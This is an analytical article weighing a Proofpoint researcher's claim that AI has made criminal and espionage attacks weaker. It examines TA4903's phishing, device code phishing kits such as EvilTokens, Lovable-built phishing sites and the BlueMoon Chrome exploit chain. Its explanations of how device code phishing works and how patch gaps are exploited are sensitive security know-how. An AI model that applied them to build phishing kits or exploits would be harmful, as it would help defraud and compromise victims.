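# Selena Larson's claim that hackers' overreliance on AI weakens their attacks

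## What Selena Larson said at IRISSCON 2026

Selena Larson is a threat researcher at Proofpoint, an American company that sells email and data security. On 11 November 2026, she told IRISSCON, a cybercrime conference in Dublin, that artificial intelligence has not significantly changed the threats organisations face and in many cases has made attacks less effective, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). She blamed attackers' overreliance on AI for the weaker attacks. Many attackers now let AI tools write their emails, websites and code, and some use the results without checking them or lack the knowledge to check them. Larson calls the faulty results "AI slop".

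A threat actor is a person or group that carries out attacks. Phishing is deception in which the attacker poses, usually by email, as someone the victim trusts. APWG, an industry group that counts phishing attacks, describes schemes that lead people to counterfeit websites and trick them into giving up passwords and financial data. The lure is the message, attachment or web page meant to persuade the victim to act. Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords or giving an outsider control of a computer. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in someone else's software. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text and program code on request. Vibe coding means making software by describing it to an LLM and reading little or none of the resulting code.

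### The record of the talk

IRISSCERT, the Irish Reporting and Information Security Service, runs IRISSCON once a year. The 2026 programme covered threats to telecommunications, cybercrime, new attack techniques and the part that human behaviour plays in security incidents, according to Help Net Security's *IRISSCON 2026 puts preparedness for cyberattacks and hybrid threats in focus* (2026). A caption in Help Net Security's *Photos* (2026), a picture report from the Aviva Stadium, independently confirms that Larson spoke there and gives her subject as the use of generative AI in attacks that arrive by email. It has nothing on what she argued. (It also calls her a "staff" threat researcher, where Infosecurity Magazine has "principal".)

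This account of what Larson said relies on one article in Infosecurity Magazine. No slides or recording appear to be public, and no other outlet seems to have reported the talk in full. The article quotes Larson using the term "AI slop", but the phrase "overly reliant" and the central claim that AI has in many cases made attacks less effective are the reporter's paraphrase. The article also contains at least one error, attributing Google's Chrome browser to Microsoft. The episode list of *DISCARDED*, a Proofpoint podcast that Larson hosts, correctly describes the same attack as a Chrome exploit chain (several exploits that together take over a computer).

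The paraphrase is still probably fair, because Larson made much the same case in her own words eight months earlier. In The CyberWire's *AI swarms and cyber alarms* (2026), a podcast episode from 10 March, she said people were "over-relying on AI" and in some cases flooding the landscape with mediocre work because they did not know what they were doing. She was a little more guarded then than the Dublin report suggests, and the transcript is the better guide to her reasoning.

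### What Proofpoint can observe

Proofpoint filters email for other organisations. Proofpoint (2026) says its customers include more than 80 of the Fortune 100, over 14,000 large enterprises and millions of smaller organisations. According to TechRepublic's *Proofpoint Exec* (2025), Davide Canali, a director of threat research there, said in September 2025 that the company scanned 3.5 billion emails a day, along with 49 billion web addresses and 3 billion attachments. Canali said this was a third of the world's email. That share is hard to believe, because worldwide email is usually estimated at hundreds of billions of messages a day, but the sample is still very large.

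The sample comes mainly from email attacks, though. Proofpoint's researchers see the messages that attackers send to its customers, the pages those messages link to and the malware they carry. They can follow a group for years and notice when its habits change. They are less likely to see an intrusion that begins without an email, such as through a stolen password or an unpatched server, and they can't see what an attacker typed into a chatbot from an email filter. They usually have to infer whether AI was used to make a message or program from traces in the finished product.

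Larson's co-host Dave Bittner pointed out a weakness in that inference to her in March. He said that filmgoers who complain about computer-generated effects notice only the bad ones. If analysts recognise AI by its blunders, they will label competent AI-assisted attacks as human work, and AI-assisted attacks as a group will look worse than they are. Larson answered that her team does find AI-generated material that is "quite good and quite impressive", and that it can still write detections for it from other features of the attack. Her answer shows that her team does not identify AI by its faults alone, but not how much good AI work the team misses. Nobody can work out that number from attacks that analysts have already labelled.

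Proofpoint holds data that could test parts of her case. TechRadar's *European cyber threats are growing much faster than other regions* (2026) cites Proofpoint figures of 8.3 clicks for every 100 threat emails delivered in Europe, against 2.0 worldwide. Comparing click rates for AI-made lures and other lures would provide direct evidence on the Dublin claim. Larson told the audience that "the data just doesn't back up" the idea of AI-strengthened attackers. The published account of her talk contains examples and her judgement of them as an experienced analyst, but no click rates, malware failure rates or campaign counts.

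### The claims, taken separately

The talk bundled together six claims of different breadth, and the evidence for one does little for the next.

Larson's broadest claim is that AI has not significantly changed the threat landscape, meaning the range of attackers and methods that defenders face. She said her listeners had heard since 2023 that AI would make attackers "better, faster and stronger", and that people with the same tools as the best developers and vulnerability researchers would automatically become better at hacking. She called this "marketing nonsense". Her objection was to the idea that AI automatically makes attackers more skilled; she said it is "only as good as its operator". Infosecurity Magazine's account of the talk acknowledges that AI has made campaigns faster and easier to scale, and that attackers can more quickly exploit weaknesses that security staff have long known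 about. Whether the landscape has changed therefore depends largely on whether speed and volume count as change.

Some of Larson's colleagues at Proofpoint seem to think AI is making attacks more effective. TechRadar's *Every organization has to invest in getting this right* (2026), which appeared five days after the Dublin talk, quotes Daniel Blackford, the company's head of threat research, as saying that "things have changed" and that the period in which defenders were ahead of attackers in using AI is shrinking. In October, Proofpoint had described AI-written phishing that lacks the familiar warning signs, according to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026). In July, it had published a survey in which 65% of organisations hit by ransomware (malware that locks up or steals data for a ransom) said AI had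 made the attack more effective. Ryan Kalember, the company's chief strategy officer, came closest to a middle position when he presented that survey, saying that AI had not fundamentally changed ransomware but had materially improved the attacks that lead to it.

Larson's talk is therefore best read as her own professional judgement, not Proofpoint's position. The company sells protection against AI-assisted attacks, so playing them down runs against its sales pitch. That is some reason to think she is sincere, though it doesn't show that she is right. By contrast, Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told a London conference in June that he had become less sceptical over the past year about AI's importance for cyber security, as Computer Weekly's *Infosecurity Europe 2026* (2026) reported.

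Larson's claim about malware is narrower and easier to check, because analysts can run recovered samples. She said that Proofpoint often finds AI-generated malware that does not work, or whose comments (the notes programmers leave in code to explain it) don't match what the program does. But people also write malware that fails, so analysts would need to compare the two failure rates, and the account of the talk gives neither. Larson's assessment in March was more mixed. She said that some AI-assisted malware plainly came from developers who did not know what they were doing, but that fairly good developers were using AI to improve their work much faster. Colleagues of hers who take malware apart were convinced that the best malware still came from people.

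Larson's evidence on lures came from one group, TA4903. This is Proofpoint's name for a threat actor that specialises in phishing and in business email compromise, which is fraud by email that impersonates or takes over a business account, usually to divert a payment. Larson said the group's lures have got worse since it started using AI. Comparing one group before and after is better evidence than a collection of bad examples, because it holds the attacker roughly constant. But the comparison covers only one group, and other things about a criminal operation, including who does the work, can change over the same months.

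Larson said that, in her opinion, flawless regional spelling may make a message less believable, because real people misspell words and make grammatical mistakes. This reverses the old advice to look out for mistakes. An experiment could test it by sending matched polished and unpolished messages to comparable groups, but the published account mentions no such experiment. By contrast, Canali said in September 2025 that 46% of users were more likely to click on phishing links generated by LLMs.

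Larson's example of an exploit written with AI was BlueMoon, an exploit chain against Chrome that first appeared in August 2026. The attackers had LLMs write exploits from information in the notes that accompany software fixes. She said the result often misbehaved and was noisy, meaning that it caused enough unusual activity for defenders to identify the attempts easily. Researchers can check that against code and logs, but these can't show how typical BlueMoon is of exploits written with AI.

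Her last claim, that defence stays the same, is also a recommendation. The argument for it is clearer in the March transcript. Once defenders have seen an attack, they can describe its characteristics and protect against them, whether a person or a machine made it. If a machine repeats the attack a million times, the pattern only becomes more familiar. Keith Mularski, the other co-host and a former FBI cybercrime investigator, raised an attack on Fortinet firewalls in which the intruders used AI to plan the work, build tools and sort through what they stole. This took them far less time than the weeks it would once have needed. Larson replied that the attack only reached devices with bad credentials, so ordinary good practice would have stopped it. Mularski agreed but doubted that organisations much smaller than the Fortune 100 could keep up with that pace.

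### Four ways for an attack to be weaker

"Less effective" covers several failings, which call for different evidence. The attack may not work at all, as when the malware crashes or the email arrives with an empty body. It may run as intended but fool fewer people. It may be easier to detect, because the fake websites all look alike or the exploit sets off alarms. Or the attacker's mistakes may reveal the people, servers or methods behind the operation to researchers and police. The Dublin account has no clear example of this last failing. Larson gave something close to one in March, when she described Trust Connect, malware with a badly made vibe-coded website whose holes researchers could probe.

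These failings don't always occur together. A noisy exploit can take over a computer before anyone reads the alert, and a clumsy lure that most recipients dismiss can still trick someone in accounts into paying an invoice. "Easier to detect" also has two meanings. It can mean that the intended victim notices the fake, in which case the lure has also failed to persuade, or that an email filter catches it before the victim sees it, in which case how convincing the wording was makes no difference.

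Whether AI weakens an attack also depends on what the attack is compared with. TA4903's AI-made lures are worse than the lures it used to make, and Larson considers BlueMoon's exploits worse than a skilled person's. But a beginner who could not have written any malware without an LLM, and who now has malware that works one time in five, has become more dangerous, even if an expert would write much better code.

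The total harm from attacks is roughly the number of attacks multiplied by the share that succeed and the average loss from each success. The four failings in Larson's examples affect the share that succeed, so they don't settle whether total harm rises or falls. AI may also increase the number of attacks, and Larson accepts that it makes campaigns faster and larger. Canali claimed in 2025 that AI had cut the effort needed to launch an attack by 95%. If so, an attacker could launch twenty attacks in the time one used to take, and the number of victims would fall only if the success rate dropped below a twentieth of its old level. The extra volume could therefore offset a large loss of quality, though TechRepublic's report gave no method for the figure, and effort is not the only limit on attackers, since filters learn to block attacks that recur often.

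Alex Holland, a principal threat researcher at the computer maker HP, said in March 2026 that many attackers were using AI to work faster and with less effort, and were giving up quality to do it (IT-Online, *‘Lazy’ AI-built attacks still breaching current defences*, 2026). The resulting campaigns were basic, Holland said, but "they still work". HP's security software catches threats on the user's own machine, after other defences have let them through. At least 14% of the email threats it identified in the last quarter of 2025, including those made without AI, had got past one or more email scanners. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) report in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that patterns from a year of investigations at the AI company Anthropic challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication is a good measure of the risk that attacker poses.

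## What Proofpoint saw in phishing campaigns

Larson's claim about worsening lures is based on TA4903, a group that began using AI tools after Proofpoint had described it in detail. Proofpoint's *TA4903*, a report from March 2024, is the baseline for the comparison.

### TA4903 before and after

TA4903 mostly targets organisations in the United States. Proofpoint began seeing its campaigns in December 2021, when the group posed as the US Department of Labor. Over the next two years it also posed as the departments of Housing and Urban Development, Transportation, Commerce and Agriculture. It typically invited companies to bid for government work. The details were in an attached PDF, usually several pages long, with a link or QR code to a website that looked like a direct copy of the department's own. Anyone who tried to sign in there gave the group the password to their email account. Campaigns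 ranged from a few hundred messages to tens of thousands.

In 2023 the group also began posing as small and medium-sized businesses. That May it sent emails in the name of fresh-produce and manufacturing companies, saying that the company had suffered a cyberattack and asking for updated bank details. To find out what happened to stolen passwords, Proofpoint's researchers entered the login for one of their own accounts on a fake Department of Transportation site. Within six days someone had logged in and searched the mailbox for phrases including "bank information" and "payment". The researchers concluded that the group was looking for conversations about money that it could hijack. They also believed that it used what it read in stolen mailboxes to choose and write to its next targets.

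The "after" half comes mainly from Proofpoint's *Device Code Phishing is an Evolution in Identity Takeover*, an undated article whose latest evidence is from May 2026. In March 2026, TA4903 took up device code phishing, which means tricking a victim into approving the attacker's sign-in on a genuine login page. The group soon did little else, and the method seemed to have replaced its business email compromise (BEC). It still posed as small businesses and government bodies. In one April campaign, it posed as a human resources contact writing about salaries, with a PDF whose QR code led to a page imitating Microsoft and DocuSign, a service for signing documents online. In another that month, it sent payment confirmations with a PDF attached and nothing in the body of the email.

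Larson discussed these emails in April on *A Device Code Explosion*, an episode of Proofpoint's *DISCARDED* podcast. She called the lures "terrible" and the blank emails a step back in sophistication. In Dublin in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine, she said the group's AI-generated emails often don't match their subject lines and attachments. She also said the group now builds its phishing sites mainly with AI coding tools, and that the sites are often simplistic and so alike in colour and layout that targets can spot them more easily.

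TA4903 was already careless in 2024, however. Proofpoint noted then that the group's PDFs often carried the same author name, that it stayed with the same hosting companies and that it used one phishing kit (ready-made software for running phishing pages) with minimal changes. Proofpoint's researchers used these habits to link the campaigns. The group's websites were therefore already repetitive, and its files traceable, two years before the switch. The empty and mismatched emails seem to be the real change, but the quality of the earlier emails is unclear, because the 2024 report describes the older lures without rating them and the word "sophisticated" comes from Infosecurity Magazine.

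### Device code phishing and its copycats

Microsoft and other companies let people sign in on devices without a proper keyboard, such as televisions and printers. The device shows a short code, which the user enters on a web page on a phone or computer to approve the sign-in. In device code phishing, as Microsoft explained in April 2026, the attacker starts this process and gives the code to a victim under a pretext, such as opening a shared document. If the victim enters the code on Microsoft's genuine page, they approve the attacker's session.

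The attacker never needs the password, and the victim completes any second security check, such as a prompt on a phone, on the attacker's behalf. In *The New Hotness in Phishing*, Taiwo and Dubree (2026) call the technique "unusually effective" because the sign-in page is real and nothing looks wrong to the user.

Researchers described the method in 2020, but at first it was hard to use on many people at once. Microsoft's codes expire after 15 minutes, so an attacker who emailed one needed the victim to read the message straight away. Jake Gionet, who studies password phishing at Proofpoint, said on the company's podcast that the early users were mostly red teams, the testers whom organisations hire to attack their own systems. In 2022 the security company Secureworks published a testing tool that got round the time limit, and a handful of real attackers experimented with it.

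State-backed spies used device code phishing before most criminals did. Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes an "active and successful" operation against governments, charities and companies that had apparently been running since August 2024, well before the AI-built kits appeared. The technique therefore does not need AI to work.

Criminals adopted it widely in the autumn of 2025. Proofpoint's *Access granted*, published that December, reports widespread campaigns by September, which its researchers found highly unusual. It also describes Graphish, a free kit that circulated on criminal forums that vet their members and required little technical skill. On the podcast, Gionet and Larson recalled a free kit released late in the year, probably Graphish. Gionet did not think the later surge would have happened without that release, but Larson thought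 it would have come eventually.

For three or four months the free kit changed slowly, mostly in its colours and images, so Gionet inferred that only a small group was using it. In February 2026, a service called EvilTokens opened a channel on the messaging app Telegram, and about a week later he began to see the method used much more widely. During ten days in April, Proofpoint counted around seven variants that looked nearly identical. Larson compared them to a street full of vendors selling knock-offs of the same designer handbag. Proofpoint's researchers could not tell whether the makers were copying known tools or giving AI models similar instructions and getting similar kits back.

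Older phishing services also began offering device code phishing. Tycoon 2FA, which specialised in getting past second security checks, started selling it after a takedown disrupted much of its infrastructure. ODx, a competitor, added another device code kit to its service.

TA4903 uses one of these kits, which looks and works much like EvilTokens but is a separate product. In April Larson said that the group had either copied something like EvilTokens or bought a service that had. By November she was saying that the group mostly made its phishing sites with AI coding tools. If TA4903 bought the kit, someone else produced most of the AI-written code, and the group's mistake was buying a poor product.

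### Errors in the kits

Gionet estimated that in roughly a third of the cases his team had seen, the kit's code revealed a fair amount of information about the attackers' own systems, none of which helped the attack. He presumed that an AI model had generated the code and that the person using it had not known it needed attention. Some attackers also exposed their control panels, the private pages from which they run a kit. Researchers could use these to learn how the kit worked and sometimes where else it was in use.

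These faults are better evidence of overreliance than the blank emails, because they are in the code itself, where analysts can examine them. But the figure of a third is one researcher's spoken estimate, and neither he nor Proofpoint's article gives a comparable figure for kits that people wrote without AI. Proofpoint withheld specifics to avoid helping criminals improve.

The leaks helped Proofpoint tell near-identical kits apart, but they don't help an employee who is about to type in a code. They can also add to the harm, because attackers left information stolen from victims exposed.

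Gionet also described a phishing page to which one attacker had added a fake browser window that served no purpose. Attackers normally use such windows to imitate a login page, but in a device code attack the victim signs in on the real one. Gionet thought the window made the page easier to detect and more likely to arouse suspicion. He was sure that the attacker had simply asked an LLM to add it, though that was a guess.

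The redundant fake window may not have hurt the attackers much. Microsoft described the same kind of window in a widespread campaign that it associated with the rise of EvilTokens, and reported a higher success rate than in traditional device code attacks. It gave no figure, and attributed the higher rate to automation and a way around the 15-minute limit.

Sarah Sabotka, a Proofpoint researcher who concentrates on email fraud, said in the same podcast episode that AI was "making threat actors dumber", to defenders' advantage. She had just described a campaign with excellent targeting and persuasion, whose author had left behind a personal email address from which she could identify a real person in about thirty seconds. She was criticizing operational security, the measures attackers take to hide their identity, servers and methods, so her remark supports the idea that attackers who use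 AI give themselves away. But she called the lures she was seeing in email fraud "amazing", which counts against the idea that their lures are getting worse.

People also make this kind of mistake without AI. In another April campaign, Proofpoint's researchers found an old Tycoon web address buried in a PDF that led to a different device code kit. They concluded that the sender had probably reused an old file without fully updating it.

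### EvilTokens

Gionet himself supplied the main counterexample, EvilTokens, which appeared to him to be largely the product of AI. Proofpoint judged that its makers used vibe coding to create and maintain it. Microsoft's investigators later found evidence that large portions were vibe coded, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts*. EvilTokens became one of the best-known services of its kind, though it should have been a poor product if vibe coding usually made attacks weak. Customers paid $1,500 to join and $500 a month after that.

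EvilTokens' most unusual feature connected a stolen mailbox to an LLM. The customer could then ask who managed payments at the organisation, or request an invoice that mimicked the ones the victim normally received. Gionet said he had not previously seen evidence of criminals doing this at any scale. The intruder in Proofpoint's earlier trap had searched for a few keywords. Help Net Security's *Microsoft disrupts EvilTokens phishing service that gave criminals access to 12,000 inboxes* (2026) reports that EvilTokens customers could have the mail summarised and translated, and could use ready-made prompts to find the organisation's "money movers" and the best people to impersonate.

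EvilTokens also used AI to help with the emails that came before the break-in. Subscribers could get messages tailored to the recipient's job, according to ITPro's *Microsoft takes down ‘EvilTokens’ hacker service that used AI*. Larson acknowledged on the podcast that EvilTokens gave customers more help with targeting and writing, and that its campaigns therefore lacked the blank emails she saw with many other kits.

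Proofpoint's *Beyond Device Code Phishing*, which promotes one of the company's products, goes further than Larson did. It describes AI-written lures as more polished and credible, using EvilTokens as its example. Most of its claims are about what attackers "can" do, and it includes no measurements.

Between February and September 2026, criminals using EvilTokens broke into more than 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. Clubic's *Microsoft et la police britannique démantèlent EvilTokens* cites figures from the exchange Coinbase showing that the operators took in about $1.1 million in cryptocurrency from some 700 addresses. This is the service's revenue and doesn't include what its customers stole.

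Microsoft and its partners then seized 50 websites and disabled more than 150 domains. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* that police in London arrested two men in September. A Microsoft spokesperson described them as alleged operators of the service, and both are on bail. Microsoft's investigators traced the infrastructure by taking the software apart and using AI tools. Careless code may have made that easier, but by then the service had been running for about seven months.

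EvilTokens shows that a largely AI-built service can do serious damage, but not how much of that damage was due to AI. The device code method was already working for Storm-2372, and nobody has published the number of emails that EvilTokens customers sent, so a success rate can't be calculated from the 12,000 inboxes. Proofpoint's researchers took the rapid uptake of the method as a sign that attackers find it "very effective". They suggested that this is because users don't know the trick yet and because LLM-generated pages look "somewhat believable". The point about believable pages is hard to reconcile with Larson's view that AI-built pages are easier for targets to detect.

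### The Lovable report

Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*, from August 2025, concerns Lovable, a commercial service that builds and hosts a website from a written description. Its researchers wrote that emails and scripts generated by LLMs had so far had little impact, but that tools that could make a website in minutes lowered the barrier to entry for criminals. Making a convincing new site had previously taken time and some knowledge of web development.

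The researchers had detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable web addresses in email every month since February 2025. One campaign that month sent hundreds of thousands of messages to more than 5,000 organisations. Its Lovable page sent visitors on to a fake Microsoft login run by Tycoon. In a smaller campaign of nearly 3,500 messages, a Lovable site posed as the delivery company UPS and collected card details itself. The criminals had based the site on a project that any other Lovable user could copy and alter by typing requests into a chat.

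Proofpoint's staff also tried Lovable and produced working phishing sites with one or two prompts and no refusals. Lovable told them it had introduced automatic checks in July 2025, and it took down one cluster of hundreds of phishing domains within a week.

"Little impact" is a more modest finding than the one Larson presented fifteen months later. It means that AI-written emails had not changed much for better or worse. The finding on websites points to more attackers, some of them unskilled. Suppose a hundred competent criminals carry on as before and a hundred beginners join them with cruder sites. The average phishing site gets worse and the number of victims goes up, though no individual criminal's work has deteriorated. An analyst who sees many poor attacks could be seeing this effect. TA4903 matters to Larson's case because it is not a beginner, so its decline would need another explanation.

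### What the emails leave open

TA4903's new emails may read worse than its old ones but still get the group into as many accounts. Proofpoint has not published how many recipients scanned the codes or approved a sign-in before or after March 2026.

A blank email also matters less in this kind of attack than in the group's older fraud. When TA4903 wrote to companies asking for new bank details, the message had no link or attachment, so it relied entirely on its wording. In a device code campaign, the recipient still sees a sender, a subject line and a PDF, and much of the persuasion can come from the PDF and the web page. The group's bid invitations worked similarly. An empty body probably still puts some people off, and Sabotka thought that even a basic filter might flag an empty email with an odd attachment. Proofpoint has not said how many such emails its filters stopped or how many people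 opened the attachment.

It isn't clear that AI caused the blanks either. Proofpoint suggested that the attackers had automated part of the campaign and either didn't know how to write a believable message or were too lazy to, or that they had forgotten the text. Larson mentioned an automated mailing program as a possibility, but such a program could fail to insert the text whether a person or an LLM had written it. Her comparison with EvilTokens suggests that the missing text may be a sign of too little AI, since the emails had text where the service helped to write them and were often blank where the kit offered no such help. The mismatched emails are better evidence for her claim because they contain AI writing that could be checked against the attachment, but the public account of her talk gives no examples or count.

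The before-and-after comparison is also weak because TA4903 changed several things at once. Within a few weeks, it adopted a new method and a new kit, and apparently gave up its old kind of fraud. A fall in quality could come from AI, inexperience with the new method, or a decision that careful emails were no longer worth the effort. In late March, Proofpoint saw a blank email from another, unidentified sender in a campaign that impersonated a US federal court. That makes an accident peculiar to TA4903 less likely, but this sender was also using device code phishing, so the email doesn't show whether AI or the method was responsible.

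Microsoft counted about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks in the first quarter of 2026 and described most of them as low-effort, generic messages. Because poor lures were so common, a clumsy email is weak evidence that AI made the attacker's work worse.

The similarity of AI-built websites helps software detect them more than it helps people. Gionet said his detection rules were very good at finding device code pages because the pages were so alike. An employee who receives one phishing email sees only one page, and can't know that hundreds of others share its blue and black colours. Larson suggested showing people screenshots of typical pages, which could help those who have seen them, but the step that gives the attacker access still takes place on Microsoft's real site.

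Other companies have described much better lures in the same wave of attacks. The security company Huntress saw device code phishing multiply among its customers in early 2026, and its *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* reports that no two lures were identical across 344 victim organisations. A speaker on a podcast that Microsoft (2026) released in May called the EvilTokens lures sophisticated, citing construction bids that used real company names.

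Part of the disagreement may come from what each company can see. Huntress described organisations that had already fallen victim, so its sample leaves out the lures that failed. Proofpoint's sample includes the hopeless lures, but an email it blocks has no chance to succeed. Its filters also can't see what happens inside a victim's Microsoft account, so its researchers had to plant a login of their own to learn what TA4903 did with stolen passwords. Microsoft runs both the sign-in page and the mailboxes, so it is better placed to count break-ins.

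Proofpoint also studies only a small part of its sample closely. Larson said on the Proofpoint podcast that the company sees hundreds of millions of password phishing attacks and attributes only a small percentage of them to anyone. To follow a group for years, analysts need recurring traces, such as the reused author name and kit that tied TA4903's campaigns together. Groups that leave fewer traces are harder to follow, so the groups whose history Proofpoint can describe are probably more careless than average.

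## The BlueMoon exploit kit

Larson's example of a poor AI-written exploit is easier to check than her phishing examples, because her colleagues at Proofpoint published an analysis of the code. Their September 2026 report, *Once in a BlueMoon*, describes an exploit kit, ready-made software that attacks the browser of anyone who opens a particular web page. Volexity, another security company, found the same kit independently. The kit's users that the two companies identified were spies, whereas the phishing evidence came mostly from fraudsters.

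BlueMoon combined two flaws in Chrome with one in Windows. Infosecurity Magazine's account of the Dublin talk miscounts the flaws and attributes Chrome to Microsoft. Both Chrome flaws were in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in web pages. Google builds Chrome from an open-source project called Chromium, and Microsoft builds its Edge browser from the same project, so Edge had the same two flaws.

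### What the kit did and who used it

A modern browser runs a web page's code inside a sandbox, which keeps the code from reaching the rest of the computer. BlueMoon needed three flaws to get out. The first gave a web page access to memory inside the JavaScript engine. The second let the attackers get past the engine's own inner sandbox and run code of their choice, but only with the limited rights of a browser tab. The third, a Windows flaw, raised those rights so that the kit could start a program outside the browser. According to IlSoftware.it's *BlueMoon*, none of the three flaws alone would have given the attackers what they wanted.

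The victim only had to click on a link in an email. In the first attacks, the linked page showed a loading screen for a few seconds while the exploit ran, then sent the visitor to a genuine website. TA412, a group that the US government tied to China's Ministry of State Security in a 2024 indictment, began these attacks on 28 August 2026. Proofpoint saw three more groups start within a week. It gives the prefix UNK to groups it hasn't yet watched long enough to number.

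| Group | First seen using BlueMoon | Targets | What it installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA412 | 28 August | US non-profits, mining companies and commodity traders | A browser extension that posed as Google's Gemini and recorded keystrokes, cookies and screenshots |
| UNK_LateNight | 2 September | US aerospace companies | ShadowPad, a program for lasting secret access that many Chinese state hackers use |
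| UNK_DoubleCheck | 2 September | A manufacturer in Vietnam | A program that fetched further malware |
| UNK_QuietRacket | 3 September | Government, consulting and financial organisations in Indonesia and Singapore | Custom malware whose full purpose is unknown |

Proofpoint considers TA412 and UNK_LateNight to be aligned with China and suspects the same of UNK_QuietRacket. It has not tied UNK_DoubleCheck to any country.

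Volexity detected the kit on 1 September while monitoring phishing against non-governmental organisations, and found a China-linked group it calls UTA0560 using it, according to CyberInsider. Volexity's *Mind the (Patch) Gap, Part 2* (Cash and Lancaster, 2026) describes another group, UTA0565, which emailed Asian government bodies on 3 and 4 September and set up copies of real websites to deliver the exploit. Proofpoint suspected two more users beyond its four. Volexity and Proofpoint use different names for groups, so their lists may overlap.

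The groups had different targets and installed different malware, but the kit had a single origin. Martin (2026), in *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit*, quotes Mark Kelly, a threat researcher at Proofpoint, who ruled out independent development because even the variable names and comments matched. Nobody has established how the groups obtained the kit. A private developer may have sold it to several of them, or an organisation close to the Chinese state may have distributed it. Kapko (2026), in *Volexity spots another China-aligned threat group exploiting Chrome and Microsoft defects*, reports that Volexity's researchers saw a coordinated effort in which several groups probably received a shared core and adapted it.

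This complicates the Dublin account, in which "the threat actors" used LLMs to write the exploits. Most of the groups, and perhaps all, received finished code. If an LLM wrote it, the spies relied on an unidentified developer who had relied on the LLM.

### The patch gap

Anyone can read a fix to Chromium as soon as developers add it to the public source code, but most people get it only when Google includes it in the next stable release of Chrome. During the time in between, called the patch gap, an attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong and build an exploit against browsers that still have the flaw.

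The researcher Salvatore Gulizia reported the first V8 flaw to Google on 4 August, according to Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)* (2026). The fix was in Chromium's public code on 7 August and in stable Chrome on 3 September, 27 days later. Chromium's developers knew about the flaw during those weeks, but it remained a zero-day for users, meaning a flaw that attackers can exploit before users have any fix.

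Jihyeon Jeong of Seoul National University reported the second V8 flaw on 6 August, and Google released a fix with Chrome 153 on 8 September, according to Help Net Security's *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026). Proofpoint confirms that this fix, too, was public before it reached users, but doesn't give the date. Microsoft also disclosed the Windows flaw on 8 September. Windows is not open source, so the kit's developer can't have learned of that flaw from a public code change.

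TA412's first known attack came three weeks after the first fix became public and six days before Chrome users received it. According to CyberScoop's *Chinese espionage groups swarm to exploit triple-link chain of zero-days*, Kelly said activity peaked on 2 and 3 September, immediately before the release. Attacks continued intermittently until at least 8 September. Google's updates take days or weeks to reach everyone, so some people still had the vulnerable version after the release.

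These dates call for a second correction to the account of the talk, in which the attackers' LLMs worked from "patch release notes". Google announced the first fix to Chrome users on 3 September, six days after TA412 began using the exploit, and even then withheld the details of the flaw. The developer must have had another source, most likely the public code change and any notes attached to it. Working out a flaw from its fix is harder than following a written description, so whoever or whatever wrote the exploit had a harder task than the account suggests.

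Kelly told Martin that a four-week gap used to be "pretty reasonable", because attackers could rarely turn a fix into a working exploit in that time. He no longer thinks the gap is reasonable. On 8 September Google began moving Chrome to a two-week release cycle, partly to get security fixes to users faster. If the 7 August fix had reached users within two weeks, they would have had it a week before the first known BlueMoon attack, unless BlueMoon's developer had also worked faster.

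### Signs of AI help

Proofpoint's researchers found nothing in BlueMoon that names an AI model as its author. They inferred that AI may have helped from several features of the code:

- The kit keeps extensive diagnostic logs of its own progress. They include a request to the person testing the exploit to copy the full log and send it back.
- Long comments record successive rounds of debugging. They explain why earlier versions failed, what the developer changed and which constraints later changes must respect.
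- One comment refers to a separate "handover" document containing the full history of the work. AI agents, which are LLM systems that carry out long tasks step by step, commonly use such files to pass work from one session or model to the next.

The code also mentions a contest in which Google pays researchers for exploits against V8. Proofpoint could not tell whether the developer had worked on the exploits for the contest.

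Proofpoint judged these traces broadly consistent with AI-assisted development but said that no single one was conclusive. Each could also have come from a human team, since a programmer and a tester working in different places would need detailed logs and explanatory comments, and might well write a handover document. The combination still makes AI help likely, because spies have little reason to explain their work in such detail in code they are about to send to their targets, whereas LLMs write such explanations without being asked.

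The published account of Larson's talk presents AI authorship as a fact, without this caution, and adds that the exploit was highly flawed and often didn't behave as intended. Proofpoint may have learned more in the two months between its report and the talk, or the reporter may have dropped a qualification, but neither Proofpoint nor Volexity appears to have published evidence for the firmer wording. The September report supports the claim that the kit was noisy, but it doesn't describe the browser exploits malfunctioning in use or give a failure rate. The kit could retry after a failed attempt, which shows that its developer expected some failures, but exploits of this type are often unreliable even when experts write them.

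The debugging comments are also evidence against overreliance in Larson's sense. Even if an LLM wrote the exploits, whoever made BlueMoon ran the code, collected the logs, found what had failed and tried again, apparently many times.

Some of the groups removed the comments and diagnostic messages before using the kit, but others carelessly left them in, which helped defenders. Proofpoint published a rule for recognising BlueMoon files that relies partly on distinctive names in the code. The rule is dated 1 September, the day before UNK_LateNight and UNK_DoubleCheck began their attacks. Because every group used the same core, a rule based on one group's files could also help to catch the others.

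### Why the kit was weak

BlueMoon's most obvious weakness was its last step. After breaking out of the browser, the standard version of the kit downloaded the attacker's program with a common command-line tool, saved it to disk and ran it. Proofpoint's researchers wrote that this gave security software several good opportunities to detect the attack, and that it was less careful than the browser exploit chains they usually see. Developers of such chains normally try to leave as few traces as possible, since a defender who notices the attack may also discover the flaw it exploits.

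Only a program can detect this noise. Someone who clicked on TA412's link saw a loading page and then a real website. Whether detection helped depended on the computer's security software and on how quickly it, or someone monitoring it, reacted. Proofpoint and Volexity have not said how many attacks such software stopped.

The other weakness was that the Windows component worked only on older versions: several releases of Windows 10, the 2019 and 2022 editions of Windows Server, and the first release of Windows 11. The kit checked the version before trying this component. On newer versions, the attackers could compromise the browser but not the rest of the computer. Microsoft no longer supports most of the vulnerable versions, though many office computers still run Windows 10. Proofpoint concluded that pairing up-to-date browser exploits with this component greatly reduced the number of suitable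 targets and the chance of success.

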